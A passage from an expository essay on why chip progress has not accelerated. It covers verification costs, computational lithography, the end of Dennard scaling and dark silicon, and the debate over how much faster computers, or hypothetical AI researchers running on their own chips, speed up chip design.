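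Foster warns against naming a single cause. He thinks the kind of complexity has changed, because chips now contain many processors running embedded software and must meet safety and security requirements. More errors therefore come from interactions between parts that each passed their own tests. If he is right, gate count is an increasingly poor measure of how much there is to check.

Verification takes up about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. By Amdahl's law, even instant verification would make projects only about twice as fast.

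### Computing the masks

Manufacturers had a similar experience with masks. Once the smallest features on a chip were narrower than the wavelength of the light that printed them, corners came out rounded, lines came out too short, and neighbouring shapes distorted each other. Manufacturers therefore distort the mask in the opposite direction, so that the errors roughly cancel out. In the usual method, optical proximity correction, a program simulates the image that the mask would produce, compares every edge with the intended one, moves the edges of the mask to compensate, and simulates again.

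This work grows faster than the chip, for reasons given in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each new node brings more shapes to correct, and each shape needs more computation because smaller errors matter. Manufacturers also began to split each dense layer across two, three or four masks. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor needs 89 masks, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*. Some approximations, such as treating the mask as infinitely thin, also stopped being accurate enough.

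NVIDIA (2024) estimates the total load at tens of billions of processor hours a year, with a typical set of masks taking 30 million hours or more. Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years of work for one processor, or a month for 40,000 processors.

Nvidia has an interest in quoting large figures, because it sells a replacement for those processors. Its cuLitho software moves the calculation to graphics processors, which do thousands of simple operations at once. In tests with the chipmaker TSMC and the software company Synopsys, the calculation ran 45 times faster for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster for masks with straight edges. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Tackles Chipmaking Process, Claims 40X Speed Up with cuLitho* (2023) reports Nvidia's estimate that cuLitho cuts the time for a single mask from several weeks to eight hours.

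Simulating the image is the step best suited to graphics processors, but it often accounts for only half of the running time, so even making it infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. Nvidia's engineers also had to rewrite the geometric calculations, such as finding where the edges of trillions of polygons cross, which are much harder to divide into identical small tasks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, report a speed-up of up to 57 times for the entire calculation.

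The reported benefit in production is far smaller. According to NVIDIA (2026), TSMC improved cost effectiveness or cycle time by 20 to 50 percent compared with ordinary processors. Faster calculation doesn't reduce cost or total time by the same proportion, because graphics processors are expensive and making a mask involves more than computing its shapes.

Engineers also have new uses for the computing power they save. One is inverse lithography, which works backward from the desired image to the best possible mask, usually one with curved shapes. It typically takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary correction. Researchers had described it for two decades, but it was too slow for whole chips. In *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing*, Nvidia's Vivek Singh expects leading factories to use the faster software for inverse lithography,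 and considers these new calculations more important than the time saved.

The work that absorbs the saved time is useful. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a small part of the time they had saved to correct the mask for several focus settings instead of one. On real wafers, this widened the range of conditions in which the pattern printed correctly by 35 percent and reduced errors in the position of edges by 19 percent. Factories need improvements like these to print smaller features.

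### Simulating transistors

Process engineers also simulate individual transistors. The program divides the device into small cells and calculates the voltage and the flow of charge in each. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many, so extra detail quickly uses up the added speed of a faster computer. At the smallest sizes, engineers need to model a material's chemistry atom by atom as well.

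Graphics processors have sped up this work as well. According to Nvidia, TSMC's chemistry simulations run 50 times faster on average. Synopsys reports a 12-fold speedup for some calculations in its transistor simulator, according to the Russian news article *Nvidia ускорит расчёты взаимодействий атомов и молекул на GPU для производства чипов* (2026). But running a simulation faster does not make it more accurate, and engineers still have to check its results against experiments.

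### Absorption and the pace of process technology

Absorption explains fairly well why chip projects stayed about the same length while design tools improved. It explains much less well how often a new node arrived, because factories can learn to print smaller transistors whether or not anyone has finished checking a processor. Memory chips have far less logic to check, yet their progress did not accelerate either.

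Computational lithography links computers to new nodes more directly. Vivek Singh calls it a traditional bottleneck in bringing new nodes to market. Many changes to the manufacturing process require engineers to recalculate the masks, so a slow calculation delays the next experiment. But the experiment also takes time. Suppose engineers spend three weeks computing masks and then wait four months for finished wafers. Cutting the calculation to eight hours shortens the round by about 15 percent, and an even faster computer could barely shorten it further.

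The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. Early chips needed little or no mask correction because their features were large compared with the wavelength of the light used to print them. Yet new nodes arrived more slowly then than in the 1990s, when computational lithography began.

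## After 2004: the end of voltage scaling and the limits on heat

Around 2004, smaller transistors stopped making processors much faster. Factories still introduced a new node about every two years, but processors would have overheated if their clock rates had kept rising as before. Engineers had long limited heat by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors, and by then they could hardly lower it any further.

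### Dennard's scaling rule

A transistor on a modern chip has a gate, an electrode separated from the silicon by a thin insulating layer. When the gate's voltage passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage, charge collects under the gate and current can flow through the silicon from one end of the transistor to the other. If engineers shorten the transistor and change nothing else, the gate loses control of the current because the voltage at the far end begins to affect the silicon under the gate.

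Robert Dennard (1981) recalled that his laboratory at IBM formed a small group in 1970 to take advantage of coming advances in lithography. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, explained how to shrink a transistor without losing control of it. They divided every dimension by the same factor κ, including the thickness of the insulator, and divided the voltages by κ too. They also multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts. The electric field, which is voltage per unit of length, then stays the same throughout the transistor. The other changes follow from this:

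- Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to area divided by the insulator's thickness, so it changes by (1/κ²) / (1/κ) = 1/κ.
- Current also falls to 1/κ.
- Delay is the time the current needs to move the stored charge, or capacitance × voltage / current. It falls to 1/κ.
- Power per transistor is voltage × current, which falls to 1/κ².
- Area per transistor falls to 1/κ² as well, so power per unit of area stays constant.

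A chip of the same size can therefore hold κ² times as many transistors, each κ times faster, and give off no more heat. To test the rule, Dennard and colleagues built transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick, so κ was 5. The electrical curves of the two versions nearly matched after the researchers adjusted for the fivefold difference in voltage and current.

### Power at a fixed voltage

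The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock rate. The table applies this to one generation, in which dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their previous size. Each number is the ratio of the new value to the previous generation's.

| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock 40% faster | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
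| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock rate | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If the voltage stays fixed and clock speed keeps rising at its usual rate, power density doubles with each generation and is 32 times as high after five. Even with a constant clock speed, power density rises about 5.7-fold over five generations.

Chipmakers had departed from the rule well before 2004, so chips were already getting hotter while voltage was still falling. According to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016), processor power rose because clock rates increased faster than the rule allowed and voltages fell more slowly. Part of the extra clock speed came from longer pipelines. A pipeline divides each instruction into stages, and shorter stages allow a faster clock. Pipelines grew from 5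 stages to more than 15, according to Hennessy's *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (2019).

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor below its threshold voltage is not completely off. Electrons have a range of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier between the transistor's source and drain. This leakage current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, but at room temperature the voltage must drop by at least 60 millivolts to reduce the current tenfold. This minimum does not depend on the transistor's size. It equals (*kT*/*q*) × ln 10, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the charge of an electron.

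In a transistor at this ideal limit, lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts multiplies the leakage by about 46. A chip with hundreds of millions of transistors would soon lose much of its power to leakage.

Engineers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, but this makes the transistor slow. In the formula that Dennard and colleagues used, current is proportional to the square of the difference between the gate voltage and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 volts and the supply falls from 1.0 to 0.7 volts. The current drops to about a third, while the charge it has to move drops only to 70 percent, so each switch takes about twice as long. In very short transistors the current depends less steeply on voltage, so the slowdown is smaller, but it remains.

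Dennard and colleagues knew in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behaviour does not scale. They considered lowering the chip's temperature in proportion to its size, but that would have disrupted the rest of the scaling rule. The problem mattered little at first, except in memory chips, because voltages were high. A typical transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts, and even their scaled-down version had a threshold of 0.4 volts. The industry used up this margin over the next thirty years.

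After that, voltage fell only slowly. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) compared two projections of how far voltage would fall between the 45 nm and 8 nm nodes. The industry's roadmap projected a fall of 38 percent, and a more cautious projection put it at 16 percent. Under Dennard's rule, voltage would have fallen by 82 percent.

### From faster clocks to more cores

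Flamm dates the stall in clock rates to 2003 and 2004. In 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and moved away from designs that depended on ever faster clocks. Its next designs ran at lower clock rates but did more work per clock cycle. For many years afterward, Intel sold no processor that ran faster than 4 GHz. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 in a mainframe processor with advanced cooling, but the mainframe processors that followed had lower clock rates.

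Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Lowering a core's clock rate and voltage by 20 percent each cuts its power to about half (0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51). Two such cores use roughly as much power as the original and together can do up to 1.6 times the work.

But a program whose steps must run one after another can use only one core, and in this example it would run 20 percent slower than before. By Amdahl's law, a program that spends a tenth of its running time on sequential steps can become at most ten times faster, however many cores it uses. Programmers also have to rewrite old programs to divide the work among cores, which takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. Adding cores therefore raised a chip's total throughput much more than its single-thread performance,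 the speed of one core on one sequential program.

Designers were also running out of ways to make a single core do more at once. Hennessy describes processors that start four instructions per clock tick in a 15-stage pipeline, so about 60 are in progress at once. Roughly 15 of these are branches, where the program can continue in different ways and the processor has to guess which one it will take. Even if each guess is right 99 percent of the time, all 15 are right only 86 percent of the time. After a wrong guess, the processor discards work and wastes the energy used on it. Heat made this waste a bigger problem, but the returns would have diminished anyway, so the end of Dennard scaling is not the only reason single-thread performance grew more slowly.

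The shift to multicore processors also reduced how much new chips helped engineers design the next ones, because extra cores let engineers run more verification tests at once but did not speed up a single long simulation.

### The 2011 forecast of dark silicon

If the number of cores doubled with every generation, performance could in principle double too, at least for programs that can use all the cores. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues examined whether this would work within a fixed power budget, using three models:

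1. The first projected the area, speed and power of transistors for five generations after 45 nm, once with the industry's roadmap and once with the more cautious figures.
2. The second described the best available trade-offs between a core's speed, area and power. The researchers collected data on 152 real processors and based the trade-offs on 20 made at 45 nm.
3. The third estimated how fast 12 parallel test programs would run on a given set of cores, taking into account caches, memory delays and the sequential part of each program.

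The budget was 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the power and area of four Intel cores at 45 nm. For each later node, the researchers tried every core design on the trade-off curves. They added cores until the area or power ran out, or until more cores hardly helped, and counted the leftover area as "dark silicon".

With the roadmap's figures, 21 percent of the chip's area would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The best chips of 2024 would run the programs 7.9 times faster on average, a gain of 16 percent a year, whereas doubling performance each generation would make them 32 times faster. With the cautious figures, the gain would be only 3.7-fold by 2018, or 14 percent a year.

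Heat and a lack of parallel work both kept parts of the chip dark. When the researchers raised the power budget as high as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times faster, because they could not use more cores. When the researchers instead kept the original power limit and assumed that 99 percent of each program could run in parallel, most programs ran only about 15 times faster. For ray tracing, a graphics calculation that splits into thousands of independent pieces, the best chip had 4,864 small cores, and only 8 percent of its area was dark.

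In the MIRI interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), Esmaeilzadeh defined dark silicon as the part of a chip that has to stay off because of power limits. The forecast's percentages also include area that would be useless for lack of parallel work. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) criticises the forecast for confusing the physical limit with Amdahl's law and for giving up on parallelism too early, when deep learning offers plenty of it. The criticism is fair for highly parallel programs, although the ray-tracing result shows that the researchers knew of such exceptions.

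Chipmakers can also run all of a chip's cores more slowly instead of switching some off. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) calls this "dim silicon". Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) had already argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that designers need not leave cores dark. Hennessy gives the example of a 14 nm Intel processor with 24 cores. One core alone can run at 3.4 GHz, but all 24 at that speed would use 255 watts, and the limit is 165. The chip's normal clock rate is therefore 2.2 GHz, about a third lower, which allows all the cores to stay on.

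Hennessy also estimated that a 64-core chip at 7 nm could keep 46 cores active within 180 watts, which leaves 28 percent dark. That is much less than the forecast's 50 percent at 8 nm, but it is also an estimate and assumes a larger power budget. The more dramatic predictions did not come true, such as the one in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that power limits would soon black out 99 percent of the chip.

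Manufacturers have to keep a chip cool enough to work, so power density would stay within a narrow range even if Dennard scaling had failed. They can hold it there by limiting the clock rate and switching off idle parts. Steady power density in product data therefore doesn't show that the scaling continued. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that chips used between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre at most nodes, and concluded that Dennard scaling had roughly held until the latest ones, but it also attributes a growing share of this stability to such power-saving techniques.

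The forecast was therefore right about the main constraint. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) still describes chips on which some cores must stay off or run slowly. The forecast's growth rates were also close to the 17 percent a year that Flamm measured for integer programs, although his tests ran one program at a time. The forecast was less accurate about the economic consequences. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought new nodes might stop paying for themselves within three to five years, but manufacturers later built 5 and 3 nm nodes, helped by demand for graphics and AI processors, which can use many parallel circuits.

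### Wires and memory

Shrinking a chip's components makes its transistors switch faster but does not make its wires carry signals faster. When every dimension of a wire shrinks by a factor of κ, its cross-section falls by κ² and its length by κ, so its resistance rises by κ. Its capacitance falls by κ. The wire's delay depends on resistance times capacitance, so it stays the same while the transistors become κ times faster.

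A wire that crosses the entire chip stays the same length, so its resistance rises by κ² with each generation. Its capacitance hardly changes, so its delay doubles. Dennard and colleagues warned that long wires would make it difficult to benefit from faster transistors. Engineers can divide a long wire into sections and put gates between them to strengthen the signal, but these gates take up area and power without computing anything.

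Main memory is even slower to respond. In Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' model of a 3.2 GHz Intel core, data take 3 clock cycles to arrive from the nearest cache and 426 from main memory. Doubling the clock rate without speeding up the memory would raise the longer wait to 852 cycles, so a program that often needs main memory would gain little. Fetching data from main memory also takes far more energy than computing with them. Hennessy quotes figures of 0.1 picojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for an access to off-chip memory.

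Larger caches reduce the number of such accesses, but with diminishing returns, and on-chip memory already accounts for about half of a processor's power.

Memory chips have a simple design, but their cells have also become harder to shrink. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. A smaller capacitor holds less charge, so leakage drains it sooner. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) describes further shrinking as increasingly difficult for this reason.

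### What better design tools could do

Better design software could reduce wasted power by finding idle circuits and stopping their clocks, and by showing where slower transistors that leak less could be used without slowing the chip. Changes to the architecture could save even more, because by Hennessy's figures only about 8 percent of the energy a processor uses for a floating-point multiplication goes to the multiplication itself. Most of the rest goes to deciding which instruction to run and moving data, and specialised chips later saved energy by reducing this overhead.

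But savings of this kind run out. If tools halve a chip's power, engineers can raise clock rates at a fixed voltage for one more generation before power density returns to its earlier level. Even a tenfold saving would last only 3.3 generations, or less than seven years at two years per generation. To restore the old growth of clock rates, tools would have had to halve power again at every node.

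More computing power also could not remove the limit on how sharply a transistor switches off. Dennard's group already used a two-dimensional computer model to calculate the currents in its transistors, and found it particularly useful for comparing designs. A more exact model can predict leakage better and help engineers find shapes that come closer to the ideal 60 millivolts. Engineers changed the shape in 2012, when they turned the silicon channel into an upright fin with the gate on several sides, and again at the 2 nm node, where the gate completely surrounds the channel. These transistors leak less at a given threshold, but the same minimum still applies at room temperature.

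### How far physics explains the record

The limit on heat explains the slowdown in processor speed after 2004 well. The timing and size both fit, because without the usual 40 percent increase in clock speed, a new generation adds about as much performance as was later measured. But the limit cannot explain why transistor density did not accelerate between 2004 and 2014, because transistors kept shrinking on a two-year cycle throughout that period.

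The end of voltage scaling cannot explain why progress did not accelerate in the three decades before 2004, when the physics was favourable. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Dennard scaling was necessary for Moore's law but not sufficient. Under Dennard scaling, every node brings the same percentage gain, so progress accelerates only if the intervals between nodes keep getting shorter. The scaling rule does not determine how long a node takes to develop. If better computers had repeatedly shortened that time, heat and voltage would not have prevented progress from accelerating.

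Defenders of the physical explanation can reply that engineers also met physical obstacles at earlier nodes and needed experiments to overcome them. In Dennard's own work, for example, simply scaling down the old transistor called for an insulator 20 nm thick, which was hard to make reliably. His group redesigned the transistor by shooting impurity atoms into the silicon at a controlled depth, so that a 35 nm insulator was enough. They built test transistors with channels from 10 micrometres down to 0.5 to check their calculations.

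Working transistors of this size existed in 1974, but by Flamm's dates memory makers did not start using the 1-micrometre node until about 1987, and Intel followed in 1989. Manufacturers still had to learn to print such transistors by the million, with few defects and at an acceptable price. Better simulations of a single transistor could not have prevented most of this 13-year delay.

Later nodes also required new equipment and materials. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* describes the move from light with a wavelength of 193 nm to extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. The new light comes from a metal plasma, only mirrors can focus it, and each machine costs more than $100 million.

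This reply bases the explanation more on experiments than on limits, and in that form the explanation is plausible for the whole period. Faster computers help engineers choose what to try, but a wafer still takes months to go through a factory. However, nodes arrived faster in the 1990s, although features were smaller than ever and there is no sign that the physical problems had become easier. The time engineers needed to solve these problems by experiment must therefore have depended not only on physics but also on how many people and firms were working on them, how much they spent, and how well they coordinated.

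## 2008 to 2023: the dispute over how much faster computers speed up chip engineers

Node dates and project lengths are only indirect evidence of how much engineers gain from better computers. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the question directly in a thought experiment about Intel, and a reader who said he had worked there replied.

### Computers from 1998 and 2018

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, answered people who said that Moore's law already reinforces itself because chip engineers use computers. He began with a saver who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. Although the saver is using wealth to earn more, his total earnings rise linearly, and they would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting. To measure the strength of such a loop, Yudkowsky suggested giving the saver an extra $10,000 and seeing how much faster his wealth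 grows afterward.

Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers faster or slower computers would only slightly change how quickly they improved chips. He assumed that chips normally doubled every 18 months, and guessed that the interval would become something like 19 months if the engineers could use only computers from 1998. He guessed something like 17 months if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could run programs on them but learn nothing from how they were built. He reasoned that computing power did not seem to limit the engineers' research, since Intel probably spent much less on it than on salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel and invited corrections.

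Economic theory gives that reason some support. A firm that spends its money well buys computers until another dollar of computing achieves no more than a dollar spent on anything else. In the simplest economic models, one percent more computing then raises research output by one percent times computing's share of the research budget. But this holds only for small changes and for more computers of the same kind, so it is little help in estimating the effect of a machine that finishes one long simulation a hundred times faster.

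With a doubling every 18 months, computers improve about 100-fold in ten years. Each answer to the thought experiment therefore implies a feedback strength, here counting only what engineers gain from their computers while their knowledge stays the same:

| Answer | Pace of progress | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's guess | doubling every 17 months with 2018 computers, every 19 with 1998 computers | about 0.01 |
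| An answer he rejected for the 2018 computers | doubling every 1.8 months | about 0.5 |
| An answer he rejected for the 1998 computers | only as many transistors added per year as in 1998 | about 1 |

### Jed's testimony

One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern research chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines and spend somewhat more on computers. He was less sure about simulating the physics of new chip technologies. Another commenter thought the real bottleneck was getting circuits to work reliably at each new node.

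Then a reader, Jed, wrote that he had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, where he ran the AI laboratory. He thought the effect was not small and that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. For example, engineers make a chip faster by finding and fixing its slowest signal paths, and the better their simulation, the smaller the safety margin they have to leave. His other example was from manufacturing. A colleague had worked out how to watch a running chip with an electron microscope, since the charges on the chip disturb the microscope's beam. He wrote much of the control software himself and used it to find the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody else could diagnose.

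Jed also disputed the idea that engineers could connect more old machines in place of new ones. He said that few people could write programs that ran well on many processors, and that changing such programs later was even harder. He is right about a single long simulation, but old machines can replace new ones for many separate tests, like those Intel ran on the Pentium 4.

Yudkowsky asked him for a rough number. Jed first guessed, and was "moderately sure", that the speed of a design cycle would closely track computing power if the number of designers and the number of errors tolerated stayed the same. With computers from ten years ahead, design cycles would then run hundreds of times faster. He thought this fitted the record, because design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex and much faster, and both changes used up computing power.

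He was much more cautious about process technology. He had never been a process designer, and much of the physical experimentation would not go any faster, so he assumed that computing power had no effect there. This matters a great deal, because the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Intel would gain little from designing roughly the same chip hundreds of times a year. Jed expected it to use the cheap computing to try more radical designs instead, such as chips without a central clock, or chips that keep more of their transistors busy. (By his estimate, only about a tenth of them changed state at each clock tick.)

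If Moore's law refers to the number of transistors, Jed's estimate hardly contradicts Yudkowsky's. Under Jed's assumption about process technology, the 2018 computers would not bring the next doubling forward by even a month. The two disagree about design, where Jed's estimate of the strength is close to 1 and Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests a far smaller one.

They also differ on the 1998 computers. Jed thought that with hundreds of times less computing power, Intel would have to design very conservatively, and new designs would appear much more slowly. Losing computing power can easily hurt more than gaining it helps, a difference that a single number for the strength of the loop doesn't show. Suppose a new node and a new design are developed in parallel and take 24 months each, with simulation accounting for 12 months of the design work. Computers twice as fast would shorten the design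 to 18 months, but the chip would still have to wait for the node. Computers half as fast would stretch the design to 36 months and delay the chip by a year.

Jed's account is a recollection and a quick estimate, and he gave no project records. In arguing from the constant length of design cycles, he also assumed that the number of designers stayed the same. Intel's teams grew considerably over those decades, so some of the extra complexity he attributed to computers must have come from extra people.

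Yudkowsky proposed a test. Single-thread performance had stopped rising quickly a few years earlier, so he asked whether Moore's law should now slow down if Intel's engineers depended on it. Jed did not expect a slowdown. He said programmers had slowly learned to spread work over dozens or hundreds of cores, so Intel could probably keep most of its gains for the next ten years, although fundamentally new kinds of simulation would be delayed. Another commenter found this too convenient, because parallel software would have to improve at just the right speed. Slower improvement would break Moore's law, and faster improvement would let Intel speed up Moore's law by buying more machines.

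Intel kept introducing a new node about every two years until 2014, which is evidence against the engineers depending strongly on single-thread performance. We can't tell from this test how much they depended on total computing power, which kept rising as they bought machines with more cores.

### Steady growth as a product of the loop

Tim Tyler, whom Yudkowsky had named as his opponent, called the experiment with Intel's computers "the wrong sum". In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he agreed that Intel's chips have only a small direct effect on work inside Intel, but argued that they also help the people who write Intel's design software, the firms that make other computer parts, and everyone who puts useful information on the internet. He believed this wider loop is why technology advances steadily at all.

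He returned to the point in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He wrote that Moore's law comes from engineers together with their culture, machines, software and networks, and that only the engineers' biology has stayed roughly constant. The observed curve therefore already includes everything that computers contributed. If engineers keep getting better computers at the usual rate, there is no reason to expect chips to improve faster than Moore's law.

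This is correct as accounting, and it also shows that the experiment is too narrow, because computers from 2018 would do more for chips if equipment makers and software companies had them too. But we cannot tell from a steady curve how much of the growth came from computers. The curve could look exactly the same if they contributed nothing and all the growth came from expanding research teams. Tyler's argument also fails if machines' share of the work changes, because the old curve then describes a different mix of people and machines.

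The economist Robin Hanson objected to the word "recursive". He pointed out that factors can form a loop, each encouraging the next, without growth accelerating. (This happens when the feedback strength is 1 or less.) He also found Yudkowsky's mathematical model extremely stark, because it left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted this logic and agreed that a loop can get stuck when its output stops rising. He said the useful question was how much a system changes when it gets much more or much less computing power. The loop could plausibly be the main cause of the exponential growth described by Moore's law if Intel's pace depended heavily on its computers, but not if it depended on them only slightly.

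He suggested that customers may value each doubling of computing power about equally, so chipmakers spend whatever it takes to achieve a certain percentage improvement and no more. If so, better computers would save Intel money without bringing the next chip forward. Albert Yu's insistence on a "two year beat" at Intel fits this idea, but the 1990s fit it less well, because new nodes arrived sooner than planned in the industry's roadmap.

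### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky guessed that faster computers only weakly speed up the work of chip engineers, who still think at human speed. He contrasted this with an imagined case in which the engineers were programs, copies of human minds running on the chips they designed, so that each new chip would make them think faster.

In the ordinary world, let *t* be calendar time and let computer speed be e^*t*, in units that make the growth rate 1. Yudkowsky assumed that speed really depends on how much time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting, which he called *y*. For human researchers *y* and *t* are the same, so the historical record cannot distinguish the two assumptions. For researchers who run on the chips, *y* passes faster as the chips improve:

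*y*′ = e^*y*

Here *y*′ is how much time passes for the researchers per unit of calendar time. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant. Computer speed is 1/(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *C*.

In the model, chip speed first doubles after 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take nine calendar months, the next 18 take 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. If the researchers speed up continuously instead of after each doubling, the total is about 26 months. This corresponds to a feedback strength of 2. Human researchers already achieve a constant growth rate, which is a strength of 1, and the researchers' speedup adds another 1.

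Under the windfall test, chips from six doublings ahead would make progress in this world 64 times faster, whereas Yudkowsky expected sealed computers from ten years ahead to save Intel's human engineers about a month. Researchers who think 64 times faster would also get past a ten-year technical obstacle in about eight weeks.

The model needs strong assumptions:

- Everyone else runs on the chips too, so that the market and the investment in factories keep up with the researchers.
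- Robots provide sensors and hands that speed up along with the minds, because otherwise the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.
- The chips have not reached physical limits.
- A mind runs faster on new chips even if they improve mainly by doing more things at once.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and noted that known physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time. He used it only to show how much the shape of a growth curve can change.

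The assumption about robots is hard to meet in chipmaking, because a wafer spends months in the factory no matter how fast the engineers think. If 6 of the 18 months are spent waiting and the rest halves with each doubling, the doublings take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and the interval never falls below six. Growth accelerates for a few generations and then settles at a faster but constant rate.

### The difficulty curve

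Yudkowsky restated the argument five years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using a conversation with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had shown a chart on which Moore's law continued at its old pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky recalls asking why minds like that would not make chips improve faster. Kurzweil answered that such minds were what would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that the work might get harder at the same rate as the minds got better at it. Yudkowsky treats this as an improvised reply that Kurzweil may no longer stand by.

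Yudkowsky himself thought that chips follow a difficulty curve, set by how much knowledge and manufacturing skill each further improvement requires. In his view, Moore's law only reflects how fast human engineers moved along this curve. Faster engineers would move along it sooner, and he saw no obvious reason for the curve to become steeper just when they arrived. He added that if difficulty rose steadily and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved the exponential growth that they did.

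This last step works only if research effort stayed constant, and Yudkowsky himself mentions that Intel put in exponentially more researchers' hours and money. Rising effort can produce steady exponential growth on a very steep curve. How steep it can be before it prevents acceleration follows from the feedback strength φ for a fixed number of human researchers. If those researchers ran on their own chips, and thinking twice as fast doubled their progress, the strength would be φ + 1:

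| Strength with human researchers | Growth in effort needed per doubling of chips | Strength if researchers run on the chips | Each doubling then takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 | half as long as the last |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 | 71% as long |
| 0 | 2 times | 1 | equally long |
| −1 | 4 times | 0 | twice as long |

Every row is consistent with human engineers having doubled chip speed at regular intervals, but growth would accelerate only in the top two rows. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on how much research effort each doubling required.

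He added in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected of Moore's law, while the difficulty rose irregularly. The idea is testable in principle, since someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he did not see how to check it with easily available data.

A January 2018 blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argued for much more steeply diminishing returns. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a straight line for over 30 years while their computing power grew exponentially. The post suggested that if designing machines is similar, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of its ability. After a time *T*, its ability would then have grown only like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line.

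According to the post, nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess. The comparison also depends on whether chess skill is measured by rating or by odds of winning, and chess results alone cannot show which scale is right for chip design. Each additional 100 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by about 1.8, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

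### The arrival of Verilog

Another way to judge the loop is to look for a jump in Moore's law when a much better design tool arrived. Verilog, a hardware description language, is a good candidate. Gateway Design Automation first developed it, and it became an IEEE standard in 1995, according to *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026). *Architectural choices for the Columbia 0.8 Teraflops machine*, a 1994 paper about a research supercomputer, calls Verilog and its competitor VHDL a major advance and says the design process had previously been hardly feasible outside large companies or research centres.

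The transistor count shows no lasting jump at that point. This is reasonable evidence against a strong feedback loop, because a tool that permanently doubled the growth rate would be obvious within a few years. It is much weaker evidence against a useful tool. If transistor counts double every 24 months and a tool saves three months once, the whole curve moves up by 9 percent and continues at its old slope. Nobody would notice that on a chart covering decades.

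There are other reasons not to expect a visible jump. Firms adopted description languages such as Verilog gradually, and Intel had been using its own since the mid-1980s. The number of transistors on a chip also depends mainly on the factory. And the languages may have prevented a slowdown. *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* (2024) says that drawing large circuit diagrams by hand was holding back the industry's growth in the 1980s.

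Processor performance did grow much faster in the 1990s, when hardware description languages such as Verilog were spreading, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much of that growth came from Verilog and how much came from faster process nodes.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists six major improvements to transistors and how long each took to get from a first prototype to mass production. Strained silicon, which speeds up a transistor by stretching its crystal, took about 12 years, and a new insulating material based on hafnium took about 40. The most recent improvement on the list, a gate that surrounds the channel, took about 34. The delays show no sign of getting shorter, although engineers' computers improved enormously over this period. Part of each delay was probably waiting, since manufacturers had no reason to adopt a difficult new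 transistor while the old one could still be improved.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, one of whom did his doctorate on semiconductor physics, expect AI researchers to be delayed by the same slow experiments and by the years it takes to build new factories.

### A measurement that would separate the positions

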